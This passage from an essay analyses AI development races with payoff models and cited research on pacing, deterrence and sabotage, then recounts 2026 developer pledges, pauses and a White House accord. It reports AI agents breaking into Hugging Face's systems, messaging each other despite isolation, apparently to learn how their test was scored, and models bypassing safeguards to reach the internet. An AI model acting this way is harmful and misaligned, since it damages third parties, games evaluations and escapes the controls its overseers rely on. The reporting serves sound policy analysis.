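A threat to race is therefore easier to believe than a threat of sanctions, because carrying it out is often profitable. But racing is harder to limit or reverse than sanctions, because a company can't forget what it learned from a training run or recall a model that others have downloaded. Racing in response to a breach also looks the same as racing out of ambition, so the offender may doubt that its rivals would slow down again if it did. And racing puts everyone in more danger, including countries and companies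 that broke no limit.

### A shared prize and a shared risk

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which could stand for profit or national power. They divide it equally if both pace or both race. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance because a developer loses control of a system it has not tested properly. The risk is 5 per cent if both pace, 20 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both race. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each developer loses a further amount L.

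A developer that races alone has an 80 per cent chance of receiving 80 and a 20 per cent chance of losing L, so its expected payoff is 64 − 0.2L. The table gives the other payoffs.

| | Developer's expected payoff | L = 50 | L = 150 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 47.5 − 0.05L | 45 | 40 | 37.5 |
| It races alone | 64 − 0.2L | 54 | 34 | 24 |
| It paces alone | 16 − 0.2L | 6 | −14 | −24 |
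| Both race | 35 − 0.3L | 20 | −10 | −25 |

Against a rival that paces, racing raises the developer's expected share of the prize by 16.5 and raises the risk by 15 percentage points, so pacing is the better reply if L is above 16.5/0.15 = 110. Against a rival that races, racing raises the expected share by 19 and the risk by 10 percentage points, so pacing is the better reply only if L is above 19/0.10 = 190.

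When L is below 110, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 110 and 190 it is a stag hunt, in which a developer wants to pace if its rival does. When L is 120, a developer should pace if it thinks its rival is at least 82 per cent likely to do so. That threshold falls to 40 per cent when L is 150 and 9 per cent when L is 180. Above 190, pacing is best whatever the rival does.

People who want their own country to race usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that they overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how racing encourages opponents to race. In the example, both points would make pacing more attractive. If a lone racer got only 60 of the prize, its expected payoff would be lower than under mutual pacing, even if L were very small.

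The thresholds depend more on how much danger one developer adds by racing than on the total danger. If a lone racer raised the risk only from 5 to 10 per cent, the threshold of 110 would rise to 490. If two racers were no more dangerous than one, L would have no effect on the best reply to a racing rival, because a developer would face a 20 per cent risk whether or not it raced. By racing, it would at least get half the prize.

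This helps explain why the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts racing however terrible the catastrophe. Investors facing an irreversible and risky decision normally gain by waiting, but in this model the advantage of being first removes much of the value of waiting, and all the players share the disaster anyway. In the worked example, by contrast, a large enough L stops the race because each developer can reduce the risk on its own by pacing.

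The example also shows that a reprisal such as a fine could deter a developer from racing without adding to the risk of catastrophe. When L is 50, a developer gains 9 by racing alone instead of pacing with its rival, so a fine of 10 would deter it. If the fine failed to deter it, the risk would stay at 20 per cent. The rival could instead threaten to race too. That would be a much heavier punishment, reducing the first racer's payoff from 54 to 20, but carrying out the threat would raise the risk to 30 per cent.

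### When the developers disagree about the danger

Suppose developer A thinks L is 200 and developer B thinks it is 50. A prefers to pace whatever B does, and B prefers to race whatever A does. So B races and expects a payoff of 54, while A paces and expects −24. If both had paced, A would have expected 37.5 and B 45.

A's promise to hold back is completely credible, which is why B can exploit it. A could deter B by committing to race if B does, because B would then choose between 45 from mutual pacing and 20 from a mutual race. Without that commitment, A's threat to race is not credible, since racing in response would leave A with −25 instead of −24. The more A fears a catastrophe, the less credible the threat becomes. With an L of 300, carrying it out would lower A's payoff by 11.

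A would be safer if it were somewhat less afraid. Suppose A thinks L is 150, and B moves first and knows A's view. If B races, A will race too, because −10 is better than −14. If B paces, A will pace, because 40 is better than 34. B therefore paces. If A thought L was only 100, it would race even if B paced, so B would have no reason to hold back. A's restraint is best protected when A is worried enough to pace if B does, but not so worried that it would pace even if B raced.

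A developer that greatly fears a catastrophe therefore has reason to hide its fear, although hiding it makes it harder to warn others. It would do better to convince its rival of the danger. If evidence persuaded B that L was above 110, B would choose to pace alongside A without any threat.

A gap in capability can produce the same kind of exploitation even if both sides fear a catastrophe equally. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Both states may pause, both may race, or each may want to do what the other does. In another case, called "Subversion", the leading state pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, and the trailing state races because this is its only chance to overtake.

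In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing is most tempting when the two states are almost level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is more uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk while racing carries a 15 per cent risk, which favours pausing. They base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of researchers, which they acknowledge are uncertain. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

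### When knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman developed an early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). The team with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

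Suppose there are two teams, each team's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team gives up all safety in the hope of winning, and the stronger team can keep a safety level only as high as its lead. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

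If losing safely were worth half as much as winning, the weaker team would have less reason to take risks, and the chance of disaster with full information would fall to 42 per cent. *Racing to the precipice* also reports that more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied rivals that have unequal capabilities but may not know how they compare. They found that a developer that learns it is far ahead can take more care, while developers that learn they are close may cut safety further. Revealing capabilities is therefore more dangerous in a close race than in a lopsided one.

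The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* decide only once, so they cannot use what they learn to punish a breach. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race that unfolds over time, in which a player that delays using a risky technology can learn more about it but may let a rival go first.

*To regulate or not* (2019; journal version 2020), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, assumes that only the unsafe developer bears the risk. Safe developers give up some payoff and move more slowly, while unsafe ones may lose what they gained. This assumption favours restraint. If a catastrophe in the worked example hurt only the developer that raced, a developer that paced alone would expect 36 instead of 16 − 0.2L, because it would get the whole prize whenever its rival failed. Han and colleagues concluded that regulation helps only under certain combinations of risk and time scale,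 since what suits each developer often suits society too.

In a 2022 paper, Han and colleagues added voluntary safety commitments to a model of a race between AI developers, with a penalty for those that made a commitment and broke it. The commitments improved the results of a short race, but the penalty made them work more like Schelling's bonds than like simple promises.

### Pacing at the speed of safety research

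*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which two firms can respond to each other continuously by changing their speed of development between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only if at least one firm's development is above the threshold.

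Each firm's profits grow at rate a with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate b with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of an endless race as a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make the race equally valuable. Their results depend on how this compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. These ranges closely match the three ranges of L in the worked example.

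If a is 2, b is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When two firms race together instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 0.5, so a hazard below 0.5 is worth accepting. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth at a rate of 1, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

Pacing requires the leading firm to wait while its rival races to catch up, after which both advance as fast as the safety threshold rises. A leader that is already far above the threshold may refuse, because waiting would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, an endless race can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

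The firms may also be able to hide new models until release. Suppose they discount future profits at a rate of 3 and the disaster rate is a constant 0.7. Pacing then survives only if a firm discovers its rival's secret progress within about 0.6 times the doubling time, which is how long a racing firm would need to double its profits against an idle rival. If the disaster rate is 0.9, the limit is about 1.8 times the doubling time. At disaster rates above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay in discovery. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

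The model leaves out several difficulties. Safety research advances on its own, so the firms never have to decide whether to pay for it, and both know exactly where the threshold is. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also considered the harm to society.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a less comfortable conclusion about transparency in an earlier model. In that model, only further development is risky, so stopping removes the danger, but a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, they always stop by a certain point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, since a firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival followed.

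Faster news that a rival has stopped can also do harm if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and a race leads to disaster after one year on average. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, rational firms can still agree to stop at the same time. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With a shorter delay, a firm gains by stopping first because a rational rival will quickly follow.

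### Why a decisive lead weakens the threat to retaliate

Suppose the AI example repeats every round with an L of 50, and that a catastrophe lowers payoffs in that round but does not end the game. Permanent racing after a breach would then deter any developer with a discount factor of at least 9/34, or about 0.26. This is much easier to satisfy than the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In both games, however, even a patient player may attack if success would leave the victim unable to respond.

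Now suppose that a developer that races alone for one round may gain a decisive lead. It would then collect the whole prize of 100 in every later round, with no further risk or competition. At a discount factor of 0.9, mutual pacing is worth 450, while a breach is worth 954 if it produces a decisive lead and 234 if it doesn't. Racing is therefore the better choice if the chance of gaining the lead is above 30 per cent.

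More patience barely changes this. However much the developer cares about the future, it will race if its chance of gaining a decisive lead is above about 31 per cent, because the benefits of that lead would last as long as the benefits of peace.

Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. A state would need to be able to prevent a devastating counterattack, including a nuclear one, and keep its advantage as others developed their own AI. A developer might still race because it believes such a lead is possible, or because it thinks its rival believes this.

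### Can a leading state promise not to dominate?

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might attack first. The provocation here is the development of powerful AI, and the retaliation is a preventive attack, such as a strike on data centres. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could prevent such an attack by promising not to use its lead to threaten its adversaries' survival. The restraint they discuss is the leader's, but it is meant to help the adversary hold back too.

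They identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that matters to a government today may mean little to it once AI has made it much richer and stronger. Other states might also have lost the power to impose any penalty. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government with peaceful intentions now may change its mind, or lose an election, before it has the chance to dominate.

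The formal model shows how demanding these problems are. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, and that domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government while the adversary would lose 200. A promise not to dominate is credible if the government would lose at least 100 by breaking it. Spending money to show good intentions does not work, because a restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 120 to avoid the war and gain the chance to dominate.

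Even a penalty that binds today's government may not be enough. The adversary would lose 200 if a peaceful government became aggressive and ignored the penalty, whereas it would certainly lose 20 from a war. It therefore holds back only if it thinks the chance of that change is at most 10 per cent.

The surest solution is a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of domination. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, or that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. This would avoid the power shift problem because the government could not be tempted by an option it did not have.

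Nobody yet knows how to give such a guarantee. Developers cannot make AI systems refuse reliably, and someone with access to a model's internal parameters can often remove its refusals cheaply. Adversaries would have to check the systems they knew about and make sure that no secret ones existed. An AI that never helped with weapons could still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. A design that prevented all this might also prevent people from correcting an AI system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

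Patell and Guest's most concrete alternative is a modern form of Schelling's bond. The United States could place many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike a cash deposit with a repayment date, this arrangement could last indefinitely. But a state strong enough to dominate its adversaries might also be able to take the chips back by force.

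The task becomes easier if the adversary is unsure that a decisive lead will ever exist. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a lead is possible and, if so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get there first. The chance of an American lead is then 30 per cent, and the adversary holds back if it thinks the chance that an American government would abuse that lead is at most one-third, instead of at most 10 per cent. If it also expects to catch up later, the promise has to last only until then.

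This relief depends on how much the adversary fears domination. If it expected domination to bring a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, it would tolerate only about a 3 per cent chance of abuse under the same uncertainty. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not reassure an adversary convinced that America would become dominant and had hostile intentions.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

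Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a different solution in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, through cyberattacks or, if those fail, physical attacks on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

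Sabotage would give a cautious developer a threat it could carry out. Developer A, which thought L was 200, expected −24 if it tolerated B's racing and −25 if it raced too. If sabotage could force B back to pacing, A would expect 37.5, before subtracting its losses from the conflict. With an even chance of success, A would gain about 31 on average, so it would sabotage B if it expected to lose less than that from the conflict. Unlike racing, successful sabotage would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

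But Myerson's principle limits how often A can attack while B is pacing. Developer B, with an L of 50, gains 9 by racing. If sabotage would leave B 30 worse off, racing must raise the probability of sabotage by at least 30 percentage points to deter it. A state that detects and sabotages 80 per cent of races can therefore attack a pacing rival at most half the time if it wants to maintain deterrence. Above that rate, B would do better to race and try to hide its data centres.

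The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states may be unable to observe each other's progress well enough for this to work. They might miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary research for one. The problem is worse because a state has to act before its rival's lead becomes decisive, when the evidence may still be weak. The victim of a mistaken attack might retaliate with force against a nuclear-armed state.

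Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later argued that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this argument leaves out what a state could do to earn that trust. The two approaches could also support each other, since a promise not to dominate would give rivals less reason to attack a project that had not crossed the line.

Researchers also disagree about how likely states are to attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues (2025), who think preventive war over AI is unlikely, at the other. If Burdette and colleagues are right, leading states have less need to reassure their adversaries, but threats to bomb data centres are also less credible. Threats of covert cyberattacks might still be credible, since a government could order them without the same risk of war.

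## What AI developers have promised and done

AI developers wrote rules for restraint long before any of them publicly slowed down. Some of those rules lapse if rivals do not also show restraint. In 2026, by contrast, each company that slowed down did so without waiting for the others and decided for itself when to end its slowdown.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out its rules for dangerous AI capabilities. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

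The clause makes OpenAI's restraint conditional and limits the retaliation in advance, since OpenAI would still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It is a weak deterrent because OpenAI says only that it may adjust its requirements, so a rival cannot be sure that it would respond. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI would also harm the public more than the company that released the dangerous system.

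Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, mainly on the grounds that the risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic replaced hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals,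 on which it grades itself.

A narrower duty to delay seems to have survived. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an imagined scenario on the forum LessWrong, describes an appendix to the policy that requires Anthropic to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it has used up its lead. On this reading, a company two months ahead would delay for at most two months, and a company level with its rivals would not have to delay at all. The rule protects Anthropic from being exploited like the cautious developer in the AI payoff example. But it makes the delay shortest in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut safety, and any rival can end the delay by catching up.

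In June 2026, Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. The critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) repeats an earlier description of this offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The pledge suits a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if all the others do. But one refusal releases every company from it, and a company that makes the pledge gives up nothing until the last rival agrees.

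### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were being tested on their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had tried to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

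This was a provocation to Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI had ordered it. The case resembles the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba, except that no human made the decision.

The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. If Hugging Face had retaliated in the four days between its disclosure and OpenAI's finding, it would have risked targeting the wrong party.

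Hugging Face could hardly have retaliated in kind, because American law generally forbids companies from breaking into someone else's computers, even an attacker's. It also does not compete with OpenAI to build the most capable models, so its response is weak evidence of how a direct rival or a government would react.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. As in in-group policing, where a group punishes its own offenders, much of the burden fell on OpenAI's own side. But OpenAI was both the offender and the judge of whether the pause had lasted long enough, and in September another of its models got around its safeguards.

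The break-in also influenced a competitor. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive cited it as one of two developments that persuaded him to call for slower progress. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei did not present the incident simply as a reason to buy from Anthropic instead, and his company had little standing to do so, since UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that agents from both companies had behaved unexpectedly.

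### Who answered the September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators employee-level access, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for anyone else to act.

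OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, also agreed that progress should slow down. The companies matched each other most readily on the part of the plan that would not slow them. A developer that gives an evaluator a desk and an access badge gives up some privacy and staff time, but does not fall behind its competitors.

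Amodei expected agreement with China to be hardest on a speed limit for self-improving AI. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage and could make everyone much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because each side in those treaties could still destroy the other after being cheated, while a developer that discovers a breach late may have no comparable way to retaliate.

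Later that month, OpenAI made a larger sacrifice when it stopped training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI later said that the pause, which also covered evaluation, came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that did not depend on what rivals did.

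OpenAI's rivals did not visibly pause with it. Tech Trenches lists two new Anthropic models released on November 9, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the slowdown, counts four new models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18. Google claimed that the last of them topped a ranking of coding agents. These releases don't show that anyone exploited OpenAI's pause, because companies work on a model for months before they release it. If a pause in training helps competitors, the effect should appear later, when the paused company would have had its next model ready.

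### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned, from theft. It also wanted to improve alignment, the agreement between the model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. No incident had caused the delay.

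The essay also revealed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (those among the most capable in existence), as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company had also postponed the full internal use of one model, and the extra time had helped it fix more than 18,000 security problems. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

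*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial. He says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12 to 23 per cent of a six- to twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

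The real sacrifice is probably smaller, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches describes an earlier and longer delay, in which Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Amodei later estimated that the company lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. That delay is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to give something up for restraint, because it postponed a finished product.

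Anthropic's new delay does not depend on what its rivals do. It will continue past January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its own progress, and rivals can't end it by racing or prolong it by holding back. The delay is therefore unconditional restraint for a short period, and it gives other developers no reason to slow down except Anthropic's example.

Amodei thinks example is powerful, and describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practice leads others to adopt it. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This might work well for publishing safety research or admitting evaluators. It seems less suited to delay, since the customers a company wins by being early may make up for the recruits it loses by being careless.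 Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, with a public agency able to extend the period.

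If each new model takes four months to develop, a 14-day wait covers about 12 per cent of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days covers between half and three-quarters. Development would slow by less than this, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Still, The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, so keeping the newest model out of the work for longer could noticeably slow development.

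No other developer publicly matched the six-week delay or the 14-day wait in the first days after the essay, but that is too short a time to conclude that none will.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI). They argued that even an AI that shared human values could escape human control if it became too much more intelligent than people. They therefore proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

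OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same. The promise concerns a distant choice, and OpenAI has not yet had to give anything up to keep it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, citing The Next Web, that OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

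OpenAI did give up some secrecy. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed on November 22 that developers measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

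A lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). At those scores, the models gave the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37 and 40 per cent, respectively. A model that scored 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the average probability would be about 50 per cent.

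He acknowledged that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared standards more urgent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model implies that publication is most dangerous in a close race.

The proposal drew a partial response. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. But he wants public agencies or licensed inspectors to be able to block training or deployment, while OpenAI relies on standards that companies agree among themselves. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

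### Who can see a pause?

Outsiders could not see Anthropic's delay when it began. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. However, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October 26 filing, made before it sold shares to the public. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties, so the filing works somewhat like a bond. For this reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The threat of a penalty makes the company's account of the past more believable, but it does not oblige Anthropic to keep waiting.

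Investors might also punish a company for slowing down. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the essay came out, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to be expensive. But the rise is hard to interpret because the stock was due to join a group of global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

Embedded evaluators could make the delay much easier to verify. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. An evaluator with access to the company's computing records could confirm when a training run began and whether staff used a new model during its first 14 days. Deciding whether a project counts as safety research or capabilities research would be harder, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

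The evaluators may not have enough access even for the easier task. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have done something valuable by letting evaluators in, but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators also need permission to report what they find, because a rival deciding whether to keep holding back cannot use a report it never sees.

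METR has examined an incident at OpenAI and assesses Anthropic's practices, so it is already close to being a shared inspector for those two companies. It would have to do the same work at Google, Meta and xAI before a delay at one company could reassure all the others.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on September 29. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four-point plan, which is built on independent audits and internal controls. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that the companies police themselves and face no penalties for failure.

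On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted the first dates, as CNA (2026) reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
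| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, confirms that the companies still face no penalty for missing a date. The dates are useful anyway because they turn a vague promise into one that a company either keeps or breaks. On January 1, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. It is harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, since each company chooses its own. The accord also doesn't limit the speed of development, so a company could comply fully while training as fast as it liked.

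Outsiders can observe computing power more easily than research. Large data centres need land, buildings and a lot of electricity, and chip purchases show up in company accounts. An observer can use this information to estimate how large a model a developer could train. But the same chips can serve customers, test safety measures or train the next model, and the building looks the same from outside whichever they are doing. To find out whether a developer has paused, an inspector would need records of what the chips are doing.

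### Candidates for a recognisable limit

None of the limits that developers have discussed is both conspicuous enough to serve as a focal point and easy for rivals to check.

| Possible limit | What outsiders can see | How a developer could comply and still race |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pre-training until a set date | Little, without an evaluator | Continue smaller experiments and improve existing models |
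| Wait before using a new model in capabilities research | Little, without an evaluator | Describe the research as safety work |
| Stay above a set perplexity | The developer's published score | Improve the model's reasoning after pre-training |
| Stay below a set amount of training computation | Chips and data centres, but not their use | Find more efficient methods |
| Never let AI build its successor without people | Little, without an evaluator | Keep people in charge in name only |

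One advantage of perplexity is that a company has already proposed it and published its own numbers. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 could become prominent simply because somebody named it first, like the letter in Schelling's puzzle, but only if developers agree on how to calculate the score.

Scores per token are not currently comparable across companies' models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their score per token look better. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 1,000. A model that divides the passage into 1,250 tokens scores 0.80, while one that divides it into 1,450 scores 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's window. OpenAI researchers replied that it would be easy to adjust for the difference,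 presumably by something like counting characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim objects that a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to ask for a fair rule.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces other weaknesses that Pachocki himself listed. Developers test on different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so others cannot check them. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. The most serious weakness for a ceiling is that training a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, adds that a developer could probably worsen its score on purpose while losing almost none of the abilities it cares about.

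Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power than limit finished models. He argues that such a limit would let developers keep accumulating better methods, which they could use all at once when it ends. A round number is a natural focal point for a cap on computation, but existing laws use different ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵. These thresholds determine which models the rules cover and do not forbid training larger ones. A fixed cap would also gradually permit more capable models, because methods improve and the same amount of computation then produces a better model.

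A ban on AI that builds its successor with no human involvement comes closest to "no gas", because it differs in kind from what developers do now. Amodei calls such full self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised for any company. He also says today's systems cannot do it, so developers could accept the ban without giving up anything they have. But they are moving towards it gradually. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. If people end up only approving work they no longer understand, a developer could break the ban in substance while appearing to respect it.

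### Antitrust law, rivals abroad and other objections

Antitrust law is an obstacle to some of these limits, because competitors who agree to restrict output normally break it. A pacing agreement between AI companies would resemble the railway cartel described earlier, except that the companies would be slowing development rather than reducing shipments. They may not be able to defend the agreement by arguing that competition is unsafe. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence from a society of professional engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to dangerous structures.

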